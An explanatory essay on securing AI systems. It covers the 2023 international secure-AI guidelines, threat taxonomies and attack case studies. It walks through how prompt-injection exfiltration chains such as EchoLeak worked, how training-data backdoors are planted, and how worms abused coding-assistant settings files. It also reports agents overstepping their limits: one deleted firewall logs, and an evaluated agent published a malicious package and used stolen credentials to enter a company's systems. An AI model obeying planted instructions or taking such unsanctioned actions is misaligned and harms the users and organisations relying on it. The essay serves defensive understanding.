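# Securing AI systems against hijacking and misuse: the threats and the case for security at the design stage

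## The 2023 agreement and the basic ideas

In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, twenty pages of advice on building and running AI systems so that attackers cannot take them over, steal from them or use them to cause harm. Agencies from sixteen other countries also signed the guidelines. In a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal, a senior US official called them the first detailed international agreement on keeping AI safe from "rogue actors", meaning malicious people, groups or states. In the same story, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, summed them up as putting security ahead of features, speed to market and low cost.

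The guidelines appeared less than four weeks after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments had agreed a declaration on the most advanced, or "frontier", AI. Claire W wrote in the NCSC's launch blog post, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, that the summit had stressed that makers should design security in, and that the guidelines took this as their key principle. But the guidelines apply to all types of AI system, as CISA pointed out, not just frontier models. The agencies use "AI" to mean machine learning, which is software that picks up patterns from data without a programmer writing out the rules. This includes spam filters trained on old email as well as chatbots.

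Some accounts of the launch mention 18 countries and others 23 organisations. Both numbers are right, because four countries signed with more than one body: the United States with three (CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI), and Estonia, Japan and Poland with two each. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) gives the total as 23 agencies from 18 countries. The UK NCSC's press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, refers to 17 other countries because it leaves Britain out of the count. Its list of signatories also omits Poland's digital ministry, so the names add up to 22.

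Companies helped draft the guidelines, including several whose products the agencies wanted to secure. The acknowledgements list Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Databricks, Scale AI, Inflection and Imbue, alongside research bodies such as RAND and the Alan Turing Institute, but the document does not record who contributed what. Silicon Republic and ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* also named Amazon, which does not appear in the acknowledgements.

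### An email assistant, part by part

Most of the vocabulary fits a single example. Suppose a company installs an assistant that reads its employees' email, summarises it and drafts replies.

The core of the assistant is a *model*, a program that has learned from data how to take in text and produce text. The model's *weights* are the numbers that hold what it learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that these numbers change repeatedly during training in response to examples. After training, the weights are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model, which makes the file worth stealing. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and these models are usually called "open-weight".

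The *prompt* is whatever the model receives as input. For the email assistant, that means the employee's request ("what needs an answer today?"), standing instructions from the firm that built the product, and the text of the emails themselves. All of this reaches the model as text, so a stranger who emails the employee has written part of the prompt. If the model treats a sentence in that email as an instruction and acts on it, the stranger has carried out a *prompt injection*. The guidelines give this as one of two examples of attacks specific to machine learning. The other is *data poisoning*, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or user feedback so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants.

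A model alone only produces text. To do anything in a mailbox, it needs *tools*, which are pieces of ordinary software that it can call on to search the inbox, add a calendar entry or send a message. The model writes a request and the surrounding code executes it. The *AI system* consists of the model, software, data, tools and permissions together. It becomes an *agent* when it chooses and takes steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. An assistant that drafts a reply and waits for the employee to press "send" is barely an agent, while one that is told to "clear my inbox" and then answers, files and deletes emails on its own plainly is. The 2023 guidelines contain little about agents, which six of the agencies later addressed in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

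The remaining terms are older than AI assistants. A *threat model* is a written account of who might attack a system, how they might do it, and what they could gain. One entry for the assistant might describe a fraudster outside the company who can email any employee, and who hides instructions in a message to make the assistant send a payment request from a trusted address. Another might describe a thief who breaks into the developer's servers to copy the weights. Securing the servers would not stop the fraudster, so it helps to write down the entries before choosing defences.

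*Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for no longer than it needs it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, extends the rule to processes that act on a user's behalf, as an email assistant does. An assistant that only summarises email needs to read one employee's inbox, but it does not need to send anything. In 2026 the agencies gave write access to any inbox in the company as an example of excessive permission. The rule will not stop an attacker from fooling the model, but it limits a successful attacker to the access the assistant had.

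A *patch* is a change to installed software that corrects a fault, or a "repair job" in one of the definitions that NIST collects. If the assistant's attachment viewer lets a malicious file run commands, the maker rewrites the faulty code and customers install the new version. A model's tendency to follow stray instructions is harder to repair because no programmer wrote the code that produces it. The maker can retrain the model, reword the standing instructions or remove a tool, but any of these may also change how the assistant handles harmless mail.

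### Secure by design and secure by default

The guidelines are based on two ideas from general software security, which ten agencies had set out that April in CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023).

To build a product that is *secure by design*, the maker treats customers' security as a core business goal before development starts, has senior executives support it, and has its engineers work from a threat model. A product that is *secure by default* reaches the customer with the important protections already on, at no extra cost, and a customer who turns one off gets a clear warning about the risk. The agencies compare these protections to seatbelts, which come with every new car.

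In the email assistant, one design decision would be to split the software so that the part that reads strangers' messages cannot send any. One default would be to ship with the "send without asking" setting switched off. A maker can provide either without the other, but cautious settings on a careless design protect the customer only until an administrator changes them, and a careful design can still ship with every risky feature enabled. Defaults are easier to change later, while changing the design may mean rebuilding the product, so the argument over timing is mostly about design. The agencies wrote in April 2023 that products secure by design would still have vulnerabilities.

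Both ideas shift responsibility for security from the customer to the maker. The UK NCSC and its partners argue that users usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks of the systems they use. The agencies therefore hold the "provider" responsible, which they define as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A firm that sells the email assistant is a provider even if it rents the model from another company. The agencies also want providers of components, such as the model, to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. Where a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell those users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

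### The four stages

The agencies say that when development moves quickly, as it does in AI, "security can often be a secondary consideration". They call for security to be a core requirement throughout a system's life, and they group their recommendations into four stages of that life.

The first is design. Providers should check that AI is the right way to do the job. They should then model the threats, including what would happen to users and wider society if an attacker compromised an AI component or the component behaved unexpectedly. If the component can trigger actions, such as amending files, the provider should restrict which actions are possible, with fail-safes outside the AI where necessary. Users should have to opt in to the riskier capabilities. The agencies also advise treating a third-party model as untrusted code, and scanning and isolating it on arrival, because a doctored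 model file can run an attacker's commands on the machine that loads it.

The second stage, development, is largely about knowing what a system is made of and where its parts came from. Providers should hold suppliers of models and data to the same standards as suppliers of other software, and for critical systems they should have an alternative ready in case a supplier fails to meet those standards. They should keep track of their models, data, prompts and logs, and be able to restore a known good version after an attack. This stage also covers *technical debt*, the shortcuts that engineers take to release software sooner but that create more work later. The agencies do not condemn it outright, but they expect AI systems to have a lot of it because development cycles are rapid and the field lacks well-established protocols.

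For deployment, the agencies recommend that developers publish a cryptographic hash of each model file as soon as training ends. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, so customers can check that the model on their servers is the one the developer trained. Providers should also control and monitor the interface through which people query the model, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct the model's abilities from its answers without access to the weights. They should release a model only after security testing, such as *red teaming*, in which testers attack the system as a real adversary would. They should also have a rehearsed plan for incidents, which the agencies describe as inevitable.

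Operation and maintenance lasts for the rest of the system's life. Providers should measure the system's outputs so that they notice sudden and gradual changes in its behaviour. They should also log its inputs, within the limits of privacy law, so that investigators can later work out what happened. With the email assistant, the log would show which message carried the fraudster's instructions. Updates should install automatically by default. Providers should test a major update as they would a new version, because a change to the data, the model or the prompts can alter how the whole system behaves. The agencies also want providers to permit outside researchers to look for flaws and report them.

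The guidelines call for security at the design phase, but much of their text covers what comes after it.

### What the guidelines leave out, and their legal force

The guidelines are not binding. Reuters, in a report carried by Insurance Journal, described the recommendations as mostly general and noted that they do not address which uses of AI are appropriate or how developers gather the data for their models. The agencies deliberately kept the scope narrow, excluding even tests of a system's safety or fairness. The document does not cover all of computer security either, and NSA (2023) advised readers to use it alongside established practice on cyber security, risk management and incident response.

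The description "mostly general" seems fair, because the text relies on phrases like "appropriate restrictions" and "where possible" and sets no numerical standard for providers to meet. Two firms could both claim to follow the advice on limiting an assistant's actions if one barred its assistant from sending email and the other only required confirmation for messages with more than fifty recipients. The second rule would not stop the fraudster in the threat model, who needs only one recipient.

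Voluntary advice can still acquire some legal weight. In a note to clients, *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that numerous state and federal laws require companies to take "reasonable" or "appropriate" security measures, and that the meaning of those words for AI systems was not yet settled. Regulators might use the guidelines as a baseline. If they did, a company that ignored the guidelines would break no rule, but after a breach it could have trouble showing that its precautions were reasonable. This was the firm's forecast, and the note cites no case in which a regulator had used the guidelines this way.

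The NCSC and CISA promised at the launch to review the guidelines regularly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's web copy (2023) still lists 27 November 2023 as its last update. Newer advice has come in separate documents, including a British code of practice for AI cyber security. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* cites the 2023 guidelines.

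## How security agencies classify the threats

The 2023 guidelines and the documents that followed them classify threats in different ways. The guidelines group attacks by their effect on the AI system. A taxonomy that the US standards institute published in March 2025 focuses on the attacker's goals, timing, knowledge and access. The 2026 guidance on agents starts with weaknesses in the system and in how an organisation runs it. Anyone who bases a threat model on one of these schemes will tend to overlook threats it has no category for.

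### Effects on the system

In 2023, the UK NCSC and its partners wrote that an attacker who exploits the machine-learning parts of a system can change how well the model classifies or predicts, enable users to take unauthorised actions, or extract sensitive information about the model. A single method, such as prompt injection, can cause several of these effects.

The agencies' list of three effects suits older kinds of machine learning best. A spam filter that starts letting a fraudster's emails through fits under changed classification performance. An email assistant that leaves an urgent message out of its summary is harder to place. If the assistant forwards an employee's mailbox to a stranger, the case fits only under unauthorised actions, because the stranger has learned very little about the model. The agencies wrote that the effects "can include" these three, so they probably did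 not mean the list to be complete. The list may be enough for a manager who wants to know what could go wrong, but an engineer also needs to know how an attacker could cause it.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning* to give researchers and standards bodies a common vocabulary. They classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities, access and knowledge.

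*Predictive* AI sorts things, as a spam filter does, or estimates quantities, and it still accounts for most industrial use. *Generative* AI produces text, images or other content. A well-known attack on predictive systems is *evasion*, in which the attacker alters an input so that the model interprets it incorrectly. Altered images have caused vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. Evasion happens while the system is in use, unlike data poisoning, which happens during training.

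The access and knowledge an attack requires help to show who could carry it out. Researchers call an attack *white-box* if the attacker knows the model's inner workings, including its weights, and *black-box* if the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. A white-box attack on a secret model requires a theft or an insider, but one on an open-weight model doesn't.

The taxonomy defines goals by the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate. An attack on *availability* makes the system slow or useless. An attack on *integrity* makes it produce wrong outputs or take wrong actions, and an attack on *privacy* obtains information about the training data, the model, or the files and accounts connected to it. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds *misuse*, in which someone gets around the owner's limits on the system. The index also has a class for supply-chain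 attacks, such as tampering with a model before the customer receives it. This class describes a means of attack rather than a goal, since a tampered model could serve any of the other goals.

Because the classification separates attackers' goals from their methods, the same method can appear several times. The index lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. It lists *indirect* prompt injection, where the instruction arrives in a document, email or web page, under all of these except misuse. This exception makes sense because someone who hides instructions in an email is not the assistant's user and is usually trying to exploit that user.

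Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures not caused by an attacker, such as inaccuracy. They also do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because they consider this too dependent on the particular use.

### Weaknesses in agents

In their May 2026 guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies divide the risks into five classes. All six agencies come from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

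*Privilege* risks come from the access an agent holds. The agencies give one example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. A frequent result is the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone tricks a program with high privileges into doing what they lack the privileges to do themselves. The class also includes stolen credentials, which let an attacker pose as a trusted agent.

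*Design and configuration* risks come from how people set up the system. In the agencies' scenario, a company uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from another firm without reviewing the component's privileges, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can use sensitive account functions because the system still relies on the old approval. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach those that handle billing and refunds.

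*Behaviour* risks are that the agent may act unexpectedly, cause harm or be open to exploitation. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a reboot. In the agencies' longer scenario, a malicious insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the evidence in the logs.

*Structural* risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. In the agencies' example, several faults combine in a group of agents that plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks for one another. A small flaw makes the agents replan repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs that others accept as true, and one agent selects a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the group.

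*Accountability* risks make it hard to establish what happened and who is responsible. If several agents jointly approve an incorrect payment, each may have made only part of the decision and kept only part of the record.

These classes overlap a good deal. According to the agencies, the firewall logs were deleted because the agent's permissions allowed it, even though the request came from outside the privileged IT group. This is a confused deputy problem, so the scenario would fit equally well under privilege. The behaviour class also includes prompt injection, data poisoning and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), as well as agents that mislead people with no attacker involved. Two analysts could easily classify the same incident differently. That would be a serious flaw in a scheme for counting incidents, but it matters less in a checklist, whose users have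 to consider all five classes anyway.

### ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Practitioners also use classifications from outside government, including ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' tactics against AI systems. ATLAS follows the *kill chain*, the sequence of steps from an attacker's first preparations to the final damage, so an analyst who spots one step can look for the next. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) calls ATLAS's threat intelligence indispensable, but considers it better suited to hunting for intruders than to deciding who is responsible for security at each stage of development.

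OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, publishes top-ten lists of risks that development teams can use as short checklists. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend OWASP and ATLAS for threat modelling, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list concentrate on flaws in language models and so may miss attacks that only agents face. Their reading list includes a newer OWASP list for agentic applications, which may cover some of these attacks.

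### Attack, misuse and uninstructed action

The word "risk" covers three kinds of problem with an AI system. In *hijacking*, an outsider makes the system act for them instead of for its owner or user, as when a fraudster hides instructions in a message to an email assistant. In *misuse*, a person with ordinary access uses the system to do harm. An employee might ask the assistant to write convincing fraudulent emails to colleagues. In the third kind, the system does something that nobody told it to do. An assistant told to tidy an inbox might delete unread messages from the legal department because that is the quickest way to empty it.

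Attacks by outsiders and misuse by legitimate users call for different defences. Batzolis and colleagues point out that legitimate users already hold valid credentials and work through the permitted interface. They do not need to be skilled hackers to misuse the system. Measures that keep outsiders away from the system or its supply chain do little to stop such misuse, so the provider has to rely on checking inputs, filtering outputs and limiting permissions.

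US agencies drew a formal line around uninstructed action in October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an action as uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it, so an agent that obeys a prompt injection counts as instructed. (The "super intelligence" of the title is simply AI. An executive order told federal agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.)

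This distinction is clear in principle, but an operator who finds that an agent has deleted files may not know for days whether someone planted an instruction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a different division in a two-part update to its general guidance on incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That second part would include both deliberate abuse of a chatbot and a chatbot's own malfunctions.

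The 2025 taxonomy covers hijacking and misuse but excludes actions an AI system takes without being instructed to. The 2026 guidance on agents covers all three, but its behaviour class does not distinguish between them.

### The procurement agent under each scheme

The agencies' main scenario for privilege risk is a good test of the schemes. An organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and it evaluates those permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to trust the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to make the agent modify contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. The logs show a trusted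 agent apparently doing its job, which delays detection.

Under the 2023 guidelines, this is an unauthorised action. The label is accurate and makes the loss clear to a finance director. But it would also apply if a stolen password or a forged invoice that fooled the model had led to the same payments, although each cause needs a different remedy. If the attacker also read confidential contracts, the guidelines' third effect would not cover it, because a contract is not information about the model.

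In the 2025 taxonomy, this case is an attack on the integrity of a generative system already in use. If the attacker also read the contracts, it would be an attack on privacy too, and the index lists compromising connected resources as well. The attacker's access and knowledge are the most useful details here. The attacker needed control of one minor tool and some idea of which requests the agent would accept, but not the weights or the training data, so protecting those would not have prevented the loss.

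However, none of the taxonomy's five criteria covers how much authority the owner had given the agent, and that authority turned a small breach into a large one. It is also unclear from the scenario how much the attacker had to manipulate the model, if at all. A compromised tool that runs with the agent's credentials could misuse them directly, without manipulating the model. That would be an ordinary software breach, and a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning would add little to an analysis of it.

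The 2026 guidance treats the case as a privilege risk because the organisation could have granted less access and reviewed it more often. Three of the other classes also apply. Evaluating permissions only once is a configuration fault, the other agents' trust is a structural risk, and the misleading logs are an accountability problem. A team that considered only the privilege risk might cut the agent's permissions and leave the logs as they were. The scheme also records almost nothing about the attacker. The classification would be the same for a criminal gang, a dishonest supplier or a resentful employee, so it doesn't help in judging which of them is likely to attack.

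### Merged stages and slow attacks

Batzolis and colleagues argue that existing schemes are too coarse because they merge stages of development that face different attackers. By their account, the 2025 taxonomy divides a model's life into two phases and treats everything upstream as a single training phase. Their own scheme has 32 stages, with a boundary wherever there is a material change in who has access, what they have access to, or how they reach it.

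The paper's worked example comes from the later stages of chatbot training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer trains the model on sample requests paired with good answers. In *preference-based alignment*, people compare the model's answers, and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. The people who curate the sample answers could poison the fine-tuning, but only someone who ranks answers or trains the software that scores them could poison the alignment. A developer who knows only that an attacker corrupted "training" does not know which contractors to investigate or which data to throw away. The paper also finds that most schemes, including the 2025 taxonomy and ATLAS, omit the retirement of a model, when old access keys may still work and an attacker may be able to claim the model's former name.

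The criticism is fair, but stage is only one of the taxonomy's five criteria. The index separates poisoned data from poisoned models and gives supply-chain attacks their own class, which recovers some of the missing detail. Finer divisions also give organisations more to adopt. Batzolis and colleagues list 53 units, including the operational and governance categories, and suggest that organisations adopt them gradually. They derived the stages by analysis and present three types of incident only as illustrations. No one has yet tested whether a team with the longer list would find more problems.

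Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that sorting attacks by type can put defences in the wrong place. Two real incidents carry the same OWASP label, "insecure plugin design". In one, a tool for sending email secretly copied messages to an outsider. In the other, a file in a software project could make a coding assistant run an attacker's commands. The first incident calls for checking where a component came from, while the second calls for isolating what a tool returns to the model. Chu therefore divides an agent into seven layers, from the model through its memory and tools to the organisation's oversight.

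A formal argument supports the division. If a defence reads only the data in one layer, such as the text of a prompt, and an attack changes only the data in another, such as stored memory, the defence receives the same input with or without the attack. It is therefore no more likely to raise an alarm when an attack occurs. This result follows almost immediately from the assumptions, and its practical importance depends on how many attacks stay within a single layer. Chu notes that dangerous attacks often cross several.

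In the more original part of the survey, Chu classifies attacks by the time between planting something harmful and the harm itself. An ordinary prompt injection takes effect immediately, some attacks persist for one session, and others carry over from one session to another. For example, an attacker might get the procurement agent to store a note in its long-term memory that a supplier has changed its bank account. Nothing happens until an invoice arrives weeks later. The earlier session contains a routine memory entry and the later one a routine lookup, so neither contains evidence of both steps. The slowest class has no fixed time limit and includes backdoors that lie dormant in a model's weights until a trigger appears, as well as behaviour that drifts gradually without any trigger.

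Chu sorted 116 papers by the layer attacked and the speed of the attack. Some papers fit in more than one place, so there were 144 entries. Only nine entries, or 6.3 per cent, covered attacks from the two slowest classes against coordination between agents, the supply of components, or governance. No benchmark in the survey tested attacks from those two classes on any layer.

The criticism identifies a real gap in how the classifications treat the speed of attacks. The 2025 taxonomy covers part of it, since its index includes backdoors and an attack during training must take effect later. But the index has no entry for planting something in an agent's memory, and none of the five 2026 classes is defined by how long an attack takes. The survey's numbers call for more caution, because Chu classified the papers without a second person checking the decisions, and the search left out hacker conference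 talks, vendor advisories and red-team reports, where some of the practical work on agents appears. Chu also holds that the neglected attacks are the most severe, but a count of papers cannot show that. Gradual drift needs no attacker, so listing it with the attacks again confuses hijacking with uninstructed action.

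## How AI systems are taken over, stolen or misused

An attacker can hide instructions in something an AI system reads, corrupt its training data, tamper with one of its components, borrow or steal its privileges, or copy the model. Someone with an ordinary account can also ask the system for help with a crime. Real attacks often combine several of these six routes. Each depends on an earlier decision about how to build or run the system, usually one that made it more useful or quicker to ship.

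### Hidden instructions in what the system reads

Most software keeps instructions and data apart, and programmers learned to do this carefully after years of attacks on websites' databases. Carelessly written sites inserted visitors' text directly into commands in SQL, a language for querying databases, so a visitor could type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

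*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, NCSC, 2025) explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for language models. The model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until the answer is complete. Nothing in this process enforces a distinction between tokens from someone entitled to give the model instructions and tokens from anyone else.

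Developers can label outside documents as data and train the model to favour the real instructions over any in those documents. Both measures make an attack harder, but the model only tends to treat labelled text as data, whereas a database enforces the separation between data and instructions every time.

The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs, and it can read any email or file that the employee using it can open. The attacker has no account at the company, cannot query Copilot, and controls only the text of one email.

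*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence and asked the reader to gather confidential project details and not to mention the email. Microsoft's classifier for catching prompt injections would have flagged a crude order addressed to Copilot, but it missed an instruction that looked like a request to a human colleague.

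The stranger's email has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot then searches the mailbox and files for relevant material and adds what it finds to the prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. If the search picks up the stranger's email, its text joins the company's internal documents in the same sequence of tokens, and Copilot follows the instructions in it.

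The attacker still has to get the data out, and Copilot could not send email on its own. The hidden instructions therefore make it include a link in its answer, with the confidential details in the web address. The owner of a web server can see every address that visitors request, so opening the link would send the data to the attacker. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not remove links written in a less common notation that puts the address on a separate line.

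At this point the employee would still have had to click the link. The researchers removed that step by turning the link into an image, since browsers load images automatically. Copilot's window could load images only from approved domains, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address passed to it. The employee's browser requested the image from Teams, which then requested it from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the confidential details. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

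Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. No customer is known to have lost data. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's vulnerability database lists it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in real use, but the people who did it were researchers testing the product. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, from February 2024, in which a malicious email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. Microsoft did not fix that flaw until July. The earlier attack required the victim to click the link, and EchoLeak's main advance was that it worked without a click.

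Three of the four weaknesses in the chain were gaps in filters or lists, which Microsoft could close one at a time. They all stemmed from the decision to let mail from strangers into the same prompt as confidential files. Reddy and Gujral point out that the attack fails if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. But an employee who asked when a new supplier planned to deliver would then get a worse answer, because the date might be in an email from an unknown sender.

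A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions could make the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing data from them. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might not have seen the data leave. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis* treats this flaw, too, as a laboratory finding, with no evidence of a campaign against real users.

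### Poisoned training data

Prompt injection requires the attacker's text to be present while the system is in use. Poisoning corrupts the model earlier, during training, and the attacker needs to control only some of the documents that the developer collects. For a large language model, the attacker can do this by publishing web pages that the developer may later collect.

Training adjusts a model's weights to make it better at predicting the next token in each document. If a few hundred documents contain a rare phrase followed each time by the same kind of text, the model learns to predict that text after the phrase. Because the phrase appears almost nowhere else, the rest of the data does little to weaken this association. Ordinary tests will probably miss the resulting backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase.

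Security researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute jointly tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

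One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest, but the extra clean text did not protect it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of its training data. Anyone can write 250 web pages, so the harder part of the attack is getting a developer to collect them and not filter them out.

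The headline number makes the study's findings seem broader than they are. Producing gibberish is simple to teach a model and not very useful to a criminal, although it could make a service unavailable. A backdoor that inserts a subtle flaw into computer code might need many more examples. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. But a model with 13 billion weights is small next to today's leading models, and the experiment caused no actual losses.

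The usual public example of poisoning with real consequences is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and a group of users fed it abuse. Within a day it was posting racist messages and Microsoft had taken it offline. Poisoning explains only part of the failure, because some of the worst posts came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to. The incident ended the product and embarrassed Microsoft.

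Tay's designers let the public's messages shape the bot's behaviour without enough checking. Developers who train on text from the open web make a similar choice when they don't record where each document came from. After an attack, they may not know which earlier version of the model is safe to restore.

### Compromised components

Developers build AI systems largely from other people's software, which they download from public registries in bundles of code called *packages*. Installing one package usually brings in others that it depends on. An attacker who takes over a popular package can run commands on the machines that install it. If the malicious code also finds the passwords or keys that a developer uses to publish packages, it can publish infected versions of that developer's packages and so spread by itself, as a *worm*.

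Two waves of such worms, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, hit software developers in May and June 2026. SC Media, in a summary of OWASP's roundup of AI security incidents for the third quarter of 2026, reported that the first wave compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million total downloads. That figure indicates how widely developers used the packages, not how many machines the worm infected. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers had compromised two employees' devices and stolen a limited amount of credential material, and it replaced security certificates as a result. A later wave planted backdoors in 32 of Red Hat's cloud-services packages and led GitHub, the site where many developers store their code, to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

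The worms also exploited the configuration files of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. A coding assistant is an agent that reads and edits a software project and runs commands in it. When a developer opens a project, the assistant looks for settings files in the project folder. These may contain standing instructions for the model and, with some assistants, commands to run automatically at certain moments.

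If a worm can write to such a settings file, it doesn't need to trick the model, because ordinary code in the assistant will run the command. Deleting the infected package will not help if the altered file stays behind, and a colleague who copies the project may copy the file too. SC Media's summary mentions this danger but does not give the number of developers' assistants that ran malicious commands, so it is unclear how much the AI tools contributed to the total damage.

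Two design decisions made this attack possible. Many teams install new versions of packages without checking them first, because this is quick and normally brings in security fixes. The makers of the assistants also let a file that arrives with a project change what the assistant does on the developer's machine. A shared settings file saves team members from configuring the tool separately, but it lets anyone who can alter the project give instructions to the assistant.

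An incident in the same roundup shows that this route does not require a malicious person. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was working on an evaluation when it found setup instructions that named a nonexistent package. The agent published a malicious package to PyPI, Python's public package registry. In about an hour, the package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company whose scanner had installed the package, and the agent used credentials from the scanner to enter the company's infrastructure.

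### Borrowed and stolen privileges

The confused deputy problem is much older than language models. Norm Hardy named it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Users could choose where this compiler saved some of its output, and the compiler also had permission to write to a protected directory where it kept usage statistics. When a user gave it the name of the billing file in that directory, the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. It could not detect that it was using its own permission to carry out a request from a user who had no permission to change the file.

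A programmer can fix a compiler like this by making it save the customer's file with the customer's permissions. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it cannot reliably identify whose wishes a piece of text expresses. EchoLeak was a confused deputy attack as well as a prompt injection, because the outsider, who could not open the company's files, used Copilot's access to them.

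An attacker who steals a password or an access token does not need to deceive anyone, because the system accepts commands that come with a valid credential. In practice, attackers combine credential theft with deception, as in the theft of about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, probably the largest cryptocurrency theft ever.

Binance published its first findings on the attack on 3 November. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) traces the attack back to June, when an engineer on the team that ran the exchange's wallets looked for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. Binance's security staff noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer's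 job was and who the engineer worked with.

In September they approached a different engineer through a genuine job site. Someone posing as a project director arranged interviews with a supposed HR representative and the supposed chief executive of a fake company. As part of the assessment, the engineer downloaded a folder of code onto a Binance computer. The code contained malware that Binance's security software did not detect.

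On 20 October the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more engineers' machines. One belonged to the engineer they had first targeted in June, and on it they found a token for deploying *containers*, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. Nine days later they logged in to the other engineer's computer with stolen credentials, deployed a container and ran a script from it. Binance's preliminary finding is that they reached the service that signs transactions. They then used an Ethereum feature that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a program, and gave their own program partial control over one of Binance's *hot wallets*, which an exchange keeps online for everyday payments.

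The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reported that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted. Binance promised to cover its users' losses and said it had replaced 98 per cent of the affected assets. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group. Kim Jong-un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

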